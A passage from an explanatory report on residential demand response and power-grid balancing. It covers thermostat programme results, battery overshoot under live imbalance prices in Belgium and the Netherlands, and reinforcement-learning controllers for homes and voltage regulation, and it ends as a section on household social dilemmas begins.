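In the worked example, each house cuts its demand by 1.5 kW for the hour, but real programmes get much less. The Californian evaluations that Bourg and colleagues reviewed, published between 2020 and 2025, average 0.54 kW per participant. For summer 2025, ecobee reports a similar 0.65 kW per device, based on an evaluation by the consultancy Demand Side Analytics. The same evaluation found that 73 per cent of homes were taking part in an average event hour.

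In Olivine's trial, some homes did not respond because their thermostats had lost their Wi-Fi connection and never received the command. Other thermostats received it but rejected it because the owner had switched off the cooling or fixed the temperature with a permanent "hold". Most of the thermostats that regularly rejected commands belonged to people who adjusted them by hand and had never set up a schedule.

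Households can also override the thermostat change. Sarran and colleagues (2021), cited by Bourg and colleagues, found that Californian households opted out 14.8 per cent of the time in the 2019 season, which cut the total reduction by the same percentage. That is higher than in the Ohio trial, where at most a tenth of households overrode a four-hour test. Utility evaluations may also overstate how well the programmes work, because utilities remove customers who often opt out.

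A fleet can still be useful when some of its thermostats do not respond. If an aggregator knows that about a quarter will not, it can promise the output of the other three-quarters. Uplight's *Record Heat, Record Performance* claims that the company's capacity predictions were 97 per cent accurate in summer 2025. Predictions can be highly accurate even when participation is mediocre, but Uplight sells the software, so its claim needs an independent check.

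The output itself is harder to predict, because it depends on the weather. These are Olivine's results with one of its two thermostat brands, and they cover only the homes that completed the event:

| Test period | Event hours | Reduction per home | Share of expected load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 6–8 p.m. | 1.23 kW | 54.5% |
| Autumn 2024 | 4–7 p.m. | 0.24 kW | 28% |
| Summer 2025 | 4–7 p.m. | 0.68 kW | 39.7% |

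The same kind of home reduced its load a fifth as much in autumn as in summer. Reductions generally grew with the outdoor temperature but shrank above 110 °F (43 °C), probably because houses warm to the higher thermostat setting sooner and their compressors restart during the event. Grid emergencies tend to occur on the hottest days, so an average over the whole summer may overstate the reduction an operator can count on in an emergency.

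A measured reduction is partly an estimate, because nobody can meter the electricity a home would otherwise have used. Olivine compared each event with the home's load on ten earlier days. Bourg and colleagues warn that such comparisons are not consistently reliable, because a home's electricity use is irregular. They also tried a comparison based on matching weather for the hottest days, but this did not give a reliable estimate. The utilities mostly used a control group of similar homes. That is probably the better method, but an aggregator often has too few comparable homes outside its programme.

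People also tire of events. In spring 2025, Olivine tried to match each thermostat's setting to the hourly price, which required a new command every hour and sent participants up to seven notifications in a single event. No thermostat completed all of its commands on any test day, and the researchers had to discard the period from their estimates of load reduction. They attribute the failure largely to notification fatigue. Silent updates might have worked better, but households would have had less warning that someone else was changing the temperature in their homes.

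## Why do controllers overshoot when they follow a live price?

Unlike a time-of-use tariff or a published day-ahead price, a live price can change while controllers are still responding to it, because it changes every few minutes with the state of the grid.

Suppose a power station fails and leaves the grid 100 MW short. The live price rises, and batteries across the country start to discharge. But the published price is a couple of minutes old, so more batteries join in after the first ones have covered the shortage. Any small group of these batteries would have helped if it had acted alone, but if 250 MW of them respond, the grid ends up with 150 MW too much power. This is an *overshoot*, a combined response that exceeds the original imbalance and creates one in the opposite direction. The price then falls and the batteries stop, again a couple of minutes late, so the shortage returns.

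### Delay and gain

A very simple model reproduces this loop:

x(t+1) = d − g × x(t)

Here x(t) is the shortage in megawatts at step t, and a negative value is a surplus. The shortage without any response is d, in this case 100 MW. Controllers respond to the shortage from one step earlier, and the *gain*, g, is the number of megawatts they supply for each megawatt of that shortage.

| Step | Shortage at g = 0.5 (MW) | Shortage at g = 1.5 (MW) |
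|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | −50 |
| 2 | 75 | 175 |
| 3 | 62.5 | −162.5 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 343.8 |
| Later | Settles near 67 | Keeps growing |

The shortage can stay constant only at d ÷ (1 + g), which is 67 MW when g is 0.5 and 40 MW when g is 1.5. Each step multiplies the distance from that level by −g, so the distance halves each time in the first case and grows by half in the second.

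Real grids are more complicated than this model. Batteries have a maximum power, so the swings would stop growing once the whole fleet was switching between its limits, and the grid operator's reserves would counter part of them. But the model does show why the delay matters. If controllers with a gain of 1.5 could correct the shortage instantly, they would hold it at 40 MW, which is better than the 67 MW reached with the weaker response. With the delay, the stronger response causes growing swings instead.

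The gain depends on how far the price moves and how strongly controllers respond. If each megawatt of shortage raises the price by €2 per megawatt-hour, and controllers supply 0.75 MW for each extra euro, the gain is 1.5. If more cheap reserves kept the rise to €1, the gain would be 0.75 and the swings would die out.

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) gives a more general result. In its model, consumers pay the real-time wholesale price, which the operator sets from a prediction of demand because it doesn't know how consumers will respond. Price elasticity measures how strongly a group adjusts its quantity when the price changes. As the largest value of the ratio of consumers' elasticity to producers' elasticity rises, prices become more volatile, and eventually the system becomes unstable. In the example above, supply increases by 0.5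 MW per euro and the controllers respond by 0.75 MW per euro, so this ratio is 1.5.

The result assumes that consumers take the price as given and don't anticipate one another's responses. It is harder to apply to a battery that switches at a fixed price, doing nothing a cent below that threshold and running at full power a cent above it. Near the threshold, a fleet of these batteries can have a very high gain even if it doesn't respond to most price changes.

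### A simulated battery fleet in Belgium

Belgium already has most of the conditions for this loop. Each supplier, generator or other company with its own schedule pays or receives the imbalance price when it deviates from that schedule. Under *single pricing*, the same price applies to surpluses and shortfalls. If the grid is short of power and the imbalance price is €300 per megawatt-hour, a company earns €3,000 for supplying 10 MWh more than it scheduled and pays €3,000 for supplying 10 MWh less.

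A company can therefore earn money by deliberately leaving its schedule when this helps the grid. Engineers call this *passive balancing*, implicit balancing or smart balancing. To encourage it, the Belgian grid operator, Elia, publishes an estimate of the imbalance price every minute, with a two-minute delay. Elia covers the remaining imbalance with reserves it controls directly.

Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, simulated what would happen if more batteries took part. They used minute-by-minute Belgian imbalances and the companies' actual reserve offers from 2023. Each battery followed a simple rule:

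- If the latest published price is above an upper threshold, discharge at full power.
- If it is below a lower threshold, charge at full power.
- Otherwise, do nothing.

The batteries took two hours to discharge from full, and the rule also kept their stored energy and daily use within limits. The researchers used 2022 prices to choose the thresholds. A fifth of the capacity belonged to owners who cared only about average profit, another fifth to cautious owners, and the rest to owners in between.

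Every minute, the simulator added the batteries' response to the historical imbalance, selected the cheapest reserves to cover what was left, and calculated a new price from those reserves. The batteries received that price two minutes later.

With 200 MW of simulated batteries, large imbalances became rarer and the balancing cost was about 12.5 per cent lower than without them. Beyond 200 MW, the cost rose again, and from 450 MW it was higher than without the simulated batteries. Bruninx and colleagues attribute the increase entirely to overshoots, which Elia had to correct with reserves.

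The simulation used battery fleets. Home thermostats, by contrast, cannot send power back to the grid, and they usually follow an aggregator's command or a price set the day before. But an aggregator could apply the same rule to home batteries, and about 112,500 of them at 4 kW each would make up 450 MW.

The 450 MW figure is less reliable than the general pattern. The historical imbalances already include whatever passive balancing companies were doing in 2023, so the simulated batteries add to an unknown amount. The simulation also leaves out reserves shared with neighbouring countries, and it adjusts the automatic reserves once a minute, while Elia adjusts them every four seconds. Perhaps most importantly, the simulated owners never change their thresholds. Real owners would probably adjust them as their profits fell, which might reduce the overshoots.

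### Why the average hides the swings

The imbalance price applies to a whole quarter-hour, but the reserves have to keep the grid balanced from second to second. Suppose the grid would be 120 MW short for 15 minutes, and 160 MW of batteries discharge in bursts that add up to half of that time. While they discharge, the grid has 40 MW too much power. While they are idle, it is 120 MW short. The average shortage falls to 40 MW, but the reserves have to swing by 160 MW every few minutes.

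The batteries in this invented example supply 80 MW on average, or 20 MWh over the quarter-hour. At €300 per MWh, their owners earn €6,000, however many times the batteries switch on and off.

Bruninx and colleagues found the same effect in their simulation. As they added batteries, the one-minute imbalances changed noticeably, but the 15-minute averages stayed almost the same because surpluses and shortages within the quarter-hour cancelled out. The official settlement data could therefore look normal while the reserves were being used much more.

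This also explains why the owners kept making money after the total balancing cost had started to rise. The settlement paid them for their average contribution but did not fully charge them for the reserves that corrected their overshoots. Their profit per megawatt fell steeply until the fleet reached about 200 MW, then more slowly, but was still positive above 450 MW. An owner who looked only at profit would have had no reason to stop. However, the calculation leaves out transmission fees, which might turn a small profit into a loss.

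Cautious owners, with 100 MW of total capacity, earned more per megawatt than the middle group, possibly because their higher thresholds kept their batteries out of situations where an overshoot was likely. If other owners noticed and copied them, the fleet might overshoot somewhat less without any new rules.

### Would better-informed companies avoid the overshoot?

The simulated batteries did not account for their own effect on the price. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) studied companies that know how much they could gain or lose.

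In one game, a power station fails and leaves the grid 200 MW short. Two companies can each supply 150 MW, and each has to decide whether to respond without knowing what the other will do. If one responds, the shortage falls to 50 MW and that company makes money. If both respond, the grid has 100 MW too much power and both lose money.

The ideal outcome is a Nash equilibrium in which exactly one company responds. But if the companies are identical and cannot communicate, they have no way to decide which one should.

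There is another equilibrium in which both companies choose at random. Let p be the probability that a company responds. The other company has no reason to prefer responding over staying out if its expected gain equals its expected loss:

(1 − p) × gain = p × loss

which gives

p = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Both companies respond with probability p². Lips and Lens calculated the gains and losses with a model of the German grid. Under German price rules, p was just under 0.4 when the companies had fast equipment and decided one minute after the failure, so about 15 per cent of games ended in an overshoot. When they had slower equipment and decided after ten minutes, p was 0.71, so half did.

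The researchers also let the companies learn from repeated games, using a model that describes people's behaviour in experiments fairly well. When the companies always chose the option with the best record, overshoots happened in at most 0.5 per cent of games on average. When their choices were partly random, the average was between 14 and 26 per cent, depending on the price rules, the equipment and the timing. Some combinations of learning settings led to overshoots in more than half of the games.

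Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in smart balancing, because it appears even in an idealised grid where companies know what is at stake. That seems a little too strong, since the risk nearly disappeared when the companies stopped choosing at random. The results do show that knowing the possible loss is not enough to prevent an overshoot. Companies also need a way to work out who should respond.

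Companies that overshoot in the game lose money, while battery owners in the Belgian simulation still make a profit. The difference probably comes from how long the response lasts. Companies in the game decide once and cannot reverse their decision when they notice a surplus, so their joint response can turn the whole quarter-hour from a shortage into a surplus. The Belgian batteries can switch back within minutes, so the quarter-hour average changes much less.

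### The Dutch swings

Companies in the Netherlands also decide for themselves how much power their equipment produces or uses, and they settle deviations every 15 minutes, according to the *National report on balancing 2022* from TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. TenneT publishes live figures for the reserves it is using and their prices. Its *balance delta* page explains that these figures are one-minute snapshots, while the financial settlement uses results for every four seconds.

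According to Lips and Lens, TenneT reported repeated swings of up to 1 GW in its reserves in November 2024. TenneT blamed companies' very large and fast responses to the live data and warned that the swings threatened the stability of the continent's grid. This is field evidence of large-scale overshoot, though it does not show which kinds of equipment were responsible.

Dutch price rules already discouraged this behaviour to some extent, but not enough to prevent the swings. When TenneT uses reserves in both directions within a quarter-hour, it can apply two prices instead of one. A company that supplied extra power then receives the lower price, even if the grid was short for part of the time.

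Lips and Lens describe four measures that TenneT took:

- It increased the delay of the live data from two to five minutes, at least temporarily.
- It increased the amount of reserves.
- It redesigned the software that controls its automatic reserves.
- It limited how fast equipment could change its output, to 20 per cent of its capacity per minute.

Under the last measure, a battery needs five minutes to go from idle to full power, while the fast equipment in the game could do this in 15 seconds. Lips and Lens found that the limit slowed swings in the reserves, which helps the grid, but slightly increased the chance that both companies would respond.

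Publishing the data later is harder to justify. TenneT wanted companies to be less certain that responding would be profitable, so that fewer would respond. In the simple model above, that would lower the gain. But the longer delay also means that companies notice an overshoot later, so each swing lasts longer. Publishing later helps only if companies become cautious enough to make up for this.

Lips and Lens think delaying the data could backfire, because companies may then also decide later in the quarter-hour, when overshoots were more likely in the game. They instead recommend making the possible gains and losses clear as early as possible and perhaps letting companies communicate. Their game covers only a power station failure at the start of a quarter-hour, so it cannot settle the question either.

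It isn't clear how the trial turned out. Lips and Lens wrote in March 2025 that the measures might not reduce the swings. TenneT's page describes the unavoidable delay only as "a few minutes" and doesn't mention the trial.

### Belgium's experience

Belgium has relied on passive balancing since before the recent battery boom. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) describes how it began. Until 2012, Elia used separate prices for surpluses and shortages. This gave companies little reason to help the grid, and in extreme situations those that had been helping often returned to their own schedules, which made the imbalance worse.

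Elia switched to single pricing in January 2012. By the middle of that year, greenhouses with small gas-fired plants had started adjusting their output to the imbalance price, which helped by up to 200 MW. Elia had not planned this. In 2013 it changed its contracts so that large companies could take part without worrying about liability. It allows only companies with physical equipment to participate and can order them back to their schedules.

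Belgium has added about 14 GW of renewable power since 2009, compared with a peak demand of about 10 GW. Over this period, its imbalances returned to their 2009 level and its contracted reserves stayed stable. Tolstrup and colleagues attribute this partly to passive balancing. But the Belgian data come largely from Elia, and Hebb presented the scheme on Elia's behalf in 2017.

Since 2008, Germany has increased its wind and solar capacity sixfold while halving the reserves it keeps. It is hard to know how much passive balancing contributed to the drop in reserves. German rules do not formally allow it, although companies probably do it anyway. According to Tolstrup and colleagues, researchers mostly attribute the drop to better forecasts, closer cooperation between grid operators and a market where companies can trade until a few minutes before delivery.

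Elia's *"Real-time price" design note II* (2025) warns that batteries and wind farms could respond fast and strongly enough to turn a shortage into a surplus within a quarter-hour. It describes this as a growing risk but reports no measured Belgian swings comparable to those in the Netherlands. Elia would prefer large batteries to sell their power as reserves, which it can control directly, but it expects many smaller devices, possibly including electric car batteries, to keep following the price. Tolstrup and colleagues report that Elia is also considering limits on how fast batteries can change their output.

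### New price formulas

Some of the risk comes from how Elia calculates the price. When the average imbalance is within 25 MW of zero, the current formula uses a neutral price because Elia doesn't want companies to respond. Outside this range, called the *deadband*, the price depends on the reserves Elia has used. In a shortage, it is the higher of the price for automatic reserves, which respond within minutes, and the price for manual reserves, which usually run for a whole quarter-hour.

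The price can therefore jump at the edge of the deadband. If the neutral price is €80 per megawatt-hour and the reserve price is €250, companies might see €80 at a shortage of 24 MW and €250 at 26 MW. That 2 MW change could start every battery with a threshold between those prices, and their response could push the imbalance back into the deadband, where they would all stop. Elia also points out that a jump like this could reward companies for deliberately making an imbalance worse before correcting it.

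Elia has shortlisted two replacements. One keeps the deadband but smooths its edges by mixing the neutral price and the reserve price. In the version that Bruninx and colleagues tested, the weight of the neutral price is:

weight = e^(−(imbalance ÷ 25)⁴)

With the same prices as before, a shortage of 24 MW gives €177 and a shortage of 26 MW gives €197, so the price rises by €20 instead of €170. But it still climbs from about €101 at 15 MW to about €246 at 35 MW, so a fairly small change in the imbalance can set off a large response. Elia gives this formula a poor score for preventing swings.

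The other candidate is an average of the two reserve prices, weighted by how much of each reserve Elia has used. If Elia uses 40 MW of automatic reserves at €100 and 10 MW of manual reserves at €400, the current formula gives €400, while the average gives €160. A small amount of expensive power no longer sets the price for everyone, so fewer batteries reach their thresholds. But companies also get a weaker signal when the grid needs help. Elia adds that this formula might encourage companies to worsen an imbalance unless there are other safeguards.

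In the Belgian simulation, the current formula and the smoothed version cost less when there were few extra batteries, while the weighted average was cheapest from 300 MW upwards. But under all three, the cost fell at first and then rose as batteries were added. Bruninx and colleagues therefore think that reducing swings within the quarter-hour matters more than choosing the best formula. They suggest requiring batteries to change their output in a prescribed way or fining those that contribute to large overshoots.

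Elia also acknowledges that a new formula cannot solve the problem alone, because the running price covers only the part of the quarter-hour that has already passed. If the grid swings from shortage to surplus and back, with an average imbalance of zero, the running price signals a shortage in the first few minutes, even though companies would do better to stay on schedule. Elia plans to keep publishing the running price and wants to add a forecast of the final price, which it trialled from September to November 2024. If many batteries followed the forecast, it could also cause an overshoot unless it accounted for their response.

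### Elia's self-learning bots

Historical data cannot show how companies would behave under a new formula, because they were responding to the old one. Elia therefore built a simulation in which software agents learn to make money from passive balancing. Each agent controls equipment similar to a battery and cannot communicate with the others. Every minute, it sees the grid's imbalance from two minutes earlier and decides how much power to supply or take. At the end of the quarter-hour, it receives a reward:

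reward = imbalance price × average position

An agent's position is how far it has departed from its schedule. The agents start by acting at random, then gradually shift to the actions that have earned them the most. Elia counts the swings within each quarter-hour and checks whether the agents reduce the overall imbalance. A formula would do well if the most profitable strategy the agents found was also a steady one.

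Elia published the results only as charts, without the number of swings under each formula, so they are hard to compare with the Belgian battery simulation. The reward uses the average position, so it doesn't directly penalize an agent for switching back and forth. This is realistic, because the actual settlement has the same weakness.

The simulation's main shortcoming is that its agents never see a live price. It calculates the price only at the end of the quarter-hour, while real Belgian companies see a new estimate every minute. The simulation therefore cannot test what happens when many batteries respond to the same published price jump. Elia lists this as something to improve, and it asked companies whether they would like to play against the bots or found the approach too abstract. In April 2025, Elia had not chosen between the two formulas and planned to make a proposal in 2026.

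## Can controllers be trained to coordinate?

Elia's bots learn alongside each other, but Elia rewards each one only for its own profit. Engineers can instead reward a group of controllers for a joint result, such as lower peak demand on their street. Both approaches are *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several agents learn in the same environment and the outcome of each agent's action can depend on what the others do.

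### Two homes and one cheap hour

In an invented example, two homes each have a car that needs 5 kWh, which a 5 kW charger delivers in one hour. Electricity costs 10 cents per kWh in the early hour and 16 cents in the late one. The feeder can carry 8 kW, enough to charge only one car at a time.

With private rewards, each agent's reward is the negative of its own home's bill, so it gets −50 cents for charging early and −80 cents for charging late. Both agents soon learn to charge early, which overloads the feeder with 10 kW every night. More training doesn't help, because the overload doesn't raise either home's bill.

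With a shared reward, both agents receive the same number, which is the negative of the two bills combined, minus another 100 cents if the load exceeds the feeder's limit.

| Home A | Home B | Feeder load | Private rewards (A, B) | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 10 kW | −50, −50 | −200 |
| Early | Late | 5 kW | −50, −80 | −130 |
| Late | Early | 5 kW | −80, −50 | −130 |
| Late | Late | 10 kW | −80, −80 | −260 |

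The best result is now one car in each hour, but the agents still have to find it. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) explains that in independent learning, the simplest method, each agent treats the others as part of the environment. A then gets −130 for charging early on some nights and −200 on others, with no information about why. As B learns, it changes the results A learns from, which researchers call *non-stationarity*.

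If both agents start by choosing at random, charging early averages −165 and charging late −195, so both shift towards the early hour. Once each charges early more than 65 per cent of the time, the late hour becomes better for both and they start to move back. Chance differences can eventually lead them to choose different hours, but until then each agent is learning from the other's old behaviour.

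The shared reward also doesn't account for which home pays more. The home that charges late spends 30 cents more every night, and its owner will want compensation or a turn to charge in the early hour.

### Training together, acting alone

A single controller could learn the best action for both homes at once, and it would need only four estimates, one for each row of the table. With 25 homes, however, it would need more than 33 million, one for each combination of early and late. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, treats such a controller mainly as a benchmark because it is often unworkable in real systems.

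The usual compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training in a simulator, software called a critic receives every agent's readings and actions and estimates the value of each combination. It can store −130 and −200 as separate estimates, which stay correct when B changes its behaviour. The training software uses the critic's estimates to adjust each home's control rule. After training, each rule chooses actions from its own home's readings, without the critic.

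The homes can then coordinate without exchanging messages, but what they can measure limits how well they do so. If home A has learned to charge early and home B late, B will still charge late when A's car is away, unless B can measure something, such as the local voltage, that shows the feeder has spare capacity.

Developers also often train one rule for all devices of the same type. In this example, two homes with the same rule and the same readings would always choose the same hour unless the rule included randomness. The best random rule would have each home charge early with a probability of 65 per cent, and the feeder would still be overloaded on more than half of nights.

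### Home batteries that adapt gradually

Homes can also settle into a stable pattern without training together if each one changes its plan slowly. Vytelingum and others proposed this for home batteries in 2010.

The cars' plans in the earlier two-hour example settled in much the same way, but here each step is a real night of charging. Suppose a district's batteries need 400 kWh over two night hours. Other customers use 300 kWh in the first hour and 500 kWh in the second, and the hour with the lower total load is cheaper. Each day, every home moves its plan a tenth of the way towards the one that would have been cheapest the day before. If charging starts evenly split, the amount in the first hour takes seven days to pass 300 kWh, the level that would make the two hours' total loads equal, and then stays between 270 and 310 kWh.

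A follow-up paper, *Decentralised Control of Micro-Storage in the Smart Grid* (Voice, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2011), added a market strategy for the electricity supplier. In tests based on British grid data, consumers with batteries averaging 10 kWh cut their energy costs by up to 16 per cent, and the method remained stable after extreme changes to the system.

Slow adaptation depends on everyone accepting it. In the example, the first hour stays cheaper for a week, so a home that immediately moves all its charging to that hour saves money. If a large vendor programmed its batteries to do this, the load could swing between the two hours every day.

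### The CityLearn districts

CityLearn is a simulator that lets researchers compare their methods on the same districts of buildings. It simplifies the buildings' energy systems, which lets engineers concentrate on the control software, according to *CityLearn v2* (2024).

*CityLearn* (2020) describes the 2020 CityLearn Challenge, in which four teams each submitted agents to control four districts of nine buildings, each district in a different climate. The organisers tested the agents on data not used in training and scored them relative to a controller with fixed rules. Every team had to use reinforcement learning, so the contest could not test whether planning with a model would have worked better.

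Later contests did not favour joint training. The 2021 winners tuned an optimiser by evolutionary search, which tries variations and keeps the best. They updated each building's settings separately, according to *Winning the CityLearn Challenge* (2022). The 2022 contest had more than 600 participants. The top entries all combined several methods, and pure reinforcement learning did worse, according to Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026) in *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*.

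The same paper compares five controllers on one CityLearn task. Twenty-five simulated homes in Vermont, each with a heat pump, solar panels and a battery, had to keep their combined load at a constant target. The researchers used January data to train the agents and fit the planning models, then tested all five controllers on February data.

| Controller | Average error | Hourly error | Hours outside 20–24 °C | Discomfort (degree-hours per home) |
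|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 42.3% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 27 |
| Central model predictive control (MPC) | 8.8% | 56.7% | 24.8% | 106 |
| Independent learners | 24.8% | 61.5% | 17.5% | 47 |
| Learners trained with a central critic | 37.8% | 71.7% | 19.2% | 126 |
| Central MPC for batteries, learners for heating | 4.8% | 57.1% | 16.8% | 103 |

In the average error, hours above and below the target cancel out. The hourly error counts every miss and gives large ones more weight.

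Both groups of pure learners followed the target less closely than central MPC. The group with a central critic also did worse than the independent learners on all four measures, although both groups received the same shared reward. The two groups used different learning algorithms, so the critic may not be the reason.

Mohammadi and colleagues prefer the combined controller, but its advantage is smaller than the average error suggests. Its hourly error is almost the same as central MPC's and still more than half the target load. Batteries only move electricity from one hour to another, so they cannot explain the fall in average load from 42 per cent above the target under fixed rules to 5 per cent above it. Most of that reduction probably came from heating the homes less. The discomfort column supports this, since the homes spent only slightly more hours outside the comfort range than under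 fixed rules, but total discomfort was almost four times as high.

Central MPC repeatedly made its largest changes in a few homes, so some households bore much more of the discomfort than others. The combined controller spread the changes more evenly.

The comparison also gave central MPC perfect forecasts of weather and ordinary demand, which no real system has. Even so, its average error rose from 1.6 per cent in January to 8.8 per cent in February because its models of the homes fitted less well.

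The learners had data from only one month. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) cites a simulation by Ceusters and colleagues in which reinforcement learning took about 19 weeks to reach 95 per cent of MPC's performance and about two years to match it. In the 2026 paper's own trial in real houses, reinforcement learning scored worst of the systems compared. The agents had trained on three months of past data but then had only 12 days in each house.

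### Voltage control

Researchers have also trained agents to keep the voltage on local networks within limits. A solar inverter can lower or raise the voltage nearby by absorbing or supplying *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy.

A simple rule called *droop control* makes each inverter absorb more reactive power as its own voltage rises, and supply more as it falls. The inverters don't need to exchange messages, but the rule ignores energy losses in the rest of the network. A central calculation called *optimal power flow* finds the settings that minimize losses while keeping every voltage within its limits. It works almost perfectly in simulation, but as *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) points out, it needs complete and accurate information about the network.

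Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, tested whether agents could do better than droop control without such a model. They simulated networks with 6, 22 and 38 agents, each controlling one solar inverter, and used three years of Portuguese demand data and Belgian solar data. All the agents received the same reward:

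reward = −(average voltage penalty) − 0.1 × (average reactive power)

The researchers tried seven learning algorithms and three formulas for the voltage penalty. A different formula worked best on each network, although the aim was always to keep the voltage within 5 per cent of its nominal value.

On the smallest network, the learned agents kept the voltage within the limits at one of the most difficult points. Power losses were lower than under droop control but higher than under optimal power flow. Wang and colleagues caution that they may not have tuned the droop rule well. On the largest network, the agents moved reactive power in the wrong direction on a winter day, which increased the power losses and the voltage error. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned one general rule for all seasons. They conclude that learning did not significantly outperform droop control overall.

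A newer test is somewhat more favourable. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on a simulated network. Compared with no control, the agents cut network losses by 3.8 per cent and droop control cut them by 1 per cent. Voltages were not a problem in ordinary conditions, even without control, so they narrowed the permitted range. Voltages then fell outside that range in 8.7 of the day's 48 half-hours without control, 6.0 with droop control and 4.9 with the trained agents.

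Another version, designed to enforce the limits more strictly, did worse than droop control on both losses and voltage. The 2026 improvement is therefore modest and depends on the training method. The test didn't compare the agents with optimal power flow, so it doesn't show how far they were from the best possible result.

In the same benchmark, one central agent controlling six flexible loads cut network losses by 34 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for droop control. That saved about 1 MWh a day, but the agent also cut customers' electricity use by roughly 17 MWh a day and moved another 11 MWh to other times. Pan and colleagues describe the reward as minus the network losses, which includes no penalty for the electricity that customers went without.

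### Unfamiliar agents, changed networks and missing messages

In the CityLearn and voltage tests above, the same researchers trained all the agents that worked together. A real street might have chargers from several companies. Suppose two companies each train a pair of chargers for the two-home example, and in each pair one charger learns to charge early and the other late. If a new street gets the early charger from both companies, both cars charge early every night. Each pair earned a reward of −130 in simulation, but the street gets −200.

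*Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) points out that agents trained separately can have problems when they work on the same network, because each home's voltage also depends on what its neighbours use.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest robustness test, with 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks. Three tasks involved voltage control, and the others involved robot hands, drones and traffic. The experiments introduced 13 kinds of disturbance, such as false sensor readings and agents that took the wrong actions. Agents that coped with one kind often failed under another. For example, a group could tolerate small errors in every agent's actions but fail when a single agent received bad readings.

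That finding matters for a street with equipment from different vendors, where one unfamiliar charger may behave differently from the rest. However, the overall results combine all four types of task, so they don't show how large the effect would be on a power network.

Training settings also had a large effect, and in half of the tasks they mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Using one rule for several agents, a common shortcut, could make a group less robust. Better settings improved performance under disturbance by about 35 per cent on average, so some of the weakness comes from poor tuning rather than from learning itself.

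When the network changes, optimal power flow can calculate the wrong settings if its map of the network is out of date, and learned agents may have adapted to conditions that no longer exist. An engineer can correct the map, but the agents may need more training. Droop control is less vulnerable because it responds to the voltage at its own location, though its settings may no longer suit the network.

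Agents that act locally may still need messages from elsewhere on the grid. Wang's agents used measurements from their whole region, and Pan's used voltages from neighbouring points and a summary of the entire network. *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2020) describes agents that exchange information to learn a common policy and can withstand failures of communication or of individual controllers. In simulation, they performed as well as a single central learner. Droop control is still the simpler protection against lost messages because it needs no communication.

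### From tens of homes to thousands

A shared reward becomes harder to learn from as the group grows. With 1,000 homes like those in the first example, one home's choice of hour changes the total bill by 30 cents. If every home tries a random hour on one night in ten, these experiments typically shift the total by about $2 from night to night. An agent has to detect its own effect among changes about seven times as large. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. Some methods divide the group's reward into estimates of each agent's contribution.

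Research on dividing responsibility among agents still uses very small groups. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) tested a method meant to learn how much each agent should contribute to keeping a shared limit, using three CityLearn buildings. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an earlier study of large residential districts in which training became less stable as the number of buildings increased.

Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. Pan and colleagues cut the training time for their 12 devices from about 17 hours to 79 seconds by running the whole simulation on a graphics processor. Faster training makes larger tests more practical, but it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem.

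Another approach is to train agents in a few homes and copy them to others. Zoltan Nagy, who helped develop CityLearn, describes a system, Merlin, that can learn in one group of buildings and then work in another. *EcoNet* (2025) describes a similar plan for a community of 17 buildings, where agents would train in simulation before moving to the real homes. Copying avoids training thousands of agents together, but it could give thousands of homes the same rule, making them more likely to act at the same time.

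There is much less evidence from real buildings. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a trial in which reinforcement learning reduced peaks and energy use in 13 buildings while keeping them comfortable, but those buildings shared a district heating network, not an electricity feeder. In *Using AI technology to balance power usage*, Nagy says systems like Merlin still need testing in more communities under realistic conditions.

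None of these studies reports a jointly trained fleet controlling homes on a working electricity grid. A company could be running one without publishing the results, but the published evidence for joint training still comes from simulations with at most a few dozen agents. Pan and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safe operation on a real grid.

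## Do self-interested controllers compete, collude or game the market?

Controllers can cause an overshoot without any strategy, simply by reacting too strongly to old information. Other problems arise because controllers serve their owners well. In a *social dilemma*, each household saves money by ignoring the costs it imposes on others, although all would pay less if they cooperated. In *tacit collusion*, competing sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each has learned that undercutting is unprofitable. *Gaming* means exploiting a flaw in a market's rules, which one company can do alone. Customers may notice only a higher bill in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, more competition helps against collusion but not when neighbours all want power in the same hours.

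### Two households that want the same hours

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) describes two households that each want to run a 5 kW appliance for the same ten hours. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour if one appliance runs and $10 if both do (far more than real prices). Running an appliance in the other half of the day instead causes its owner $300 worth of inconvenience.

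| Household A | Household B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred time | Preferred time | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Preferred time | Moves | $250 | $550 | $800 |
| Moves | Preferred time | $550 | $250 | $800 |
| Moves | Moves | $800 | $800 | $1,600 |

A pays less by keeping its preferred time whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both stay and pay $500 each. If one moved, they would save $200 between them, but the one that moved would lose $50.

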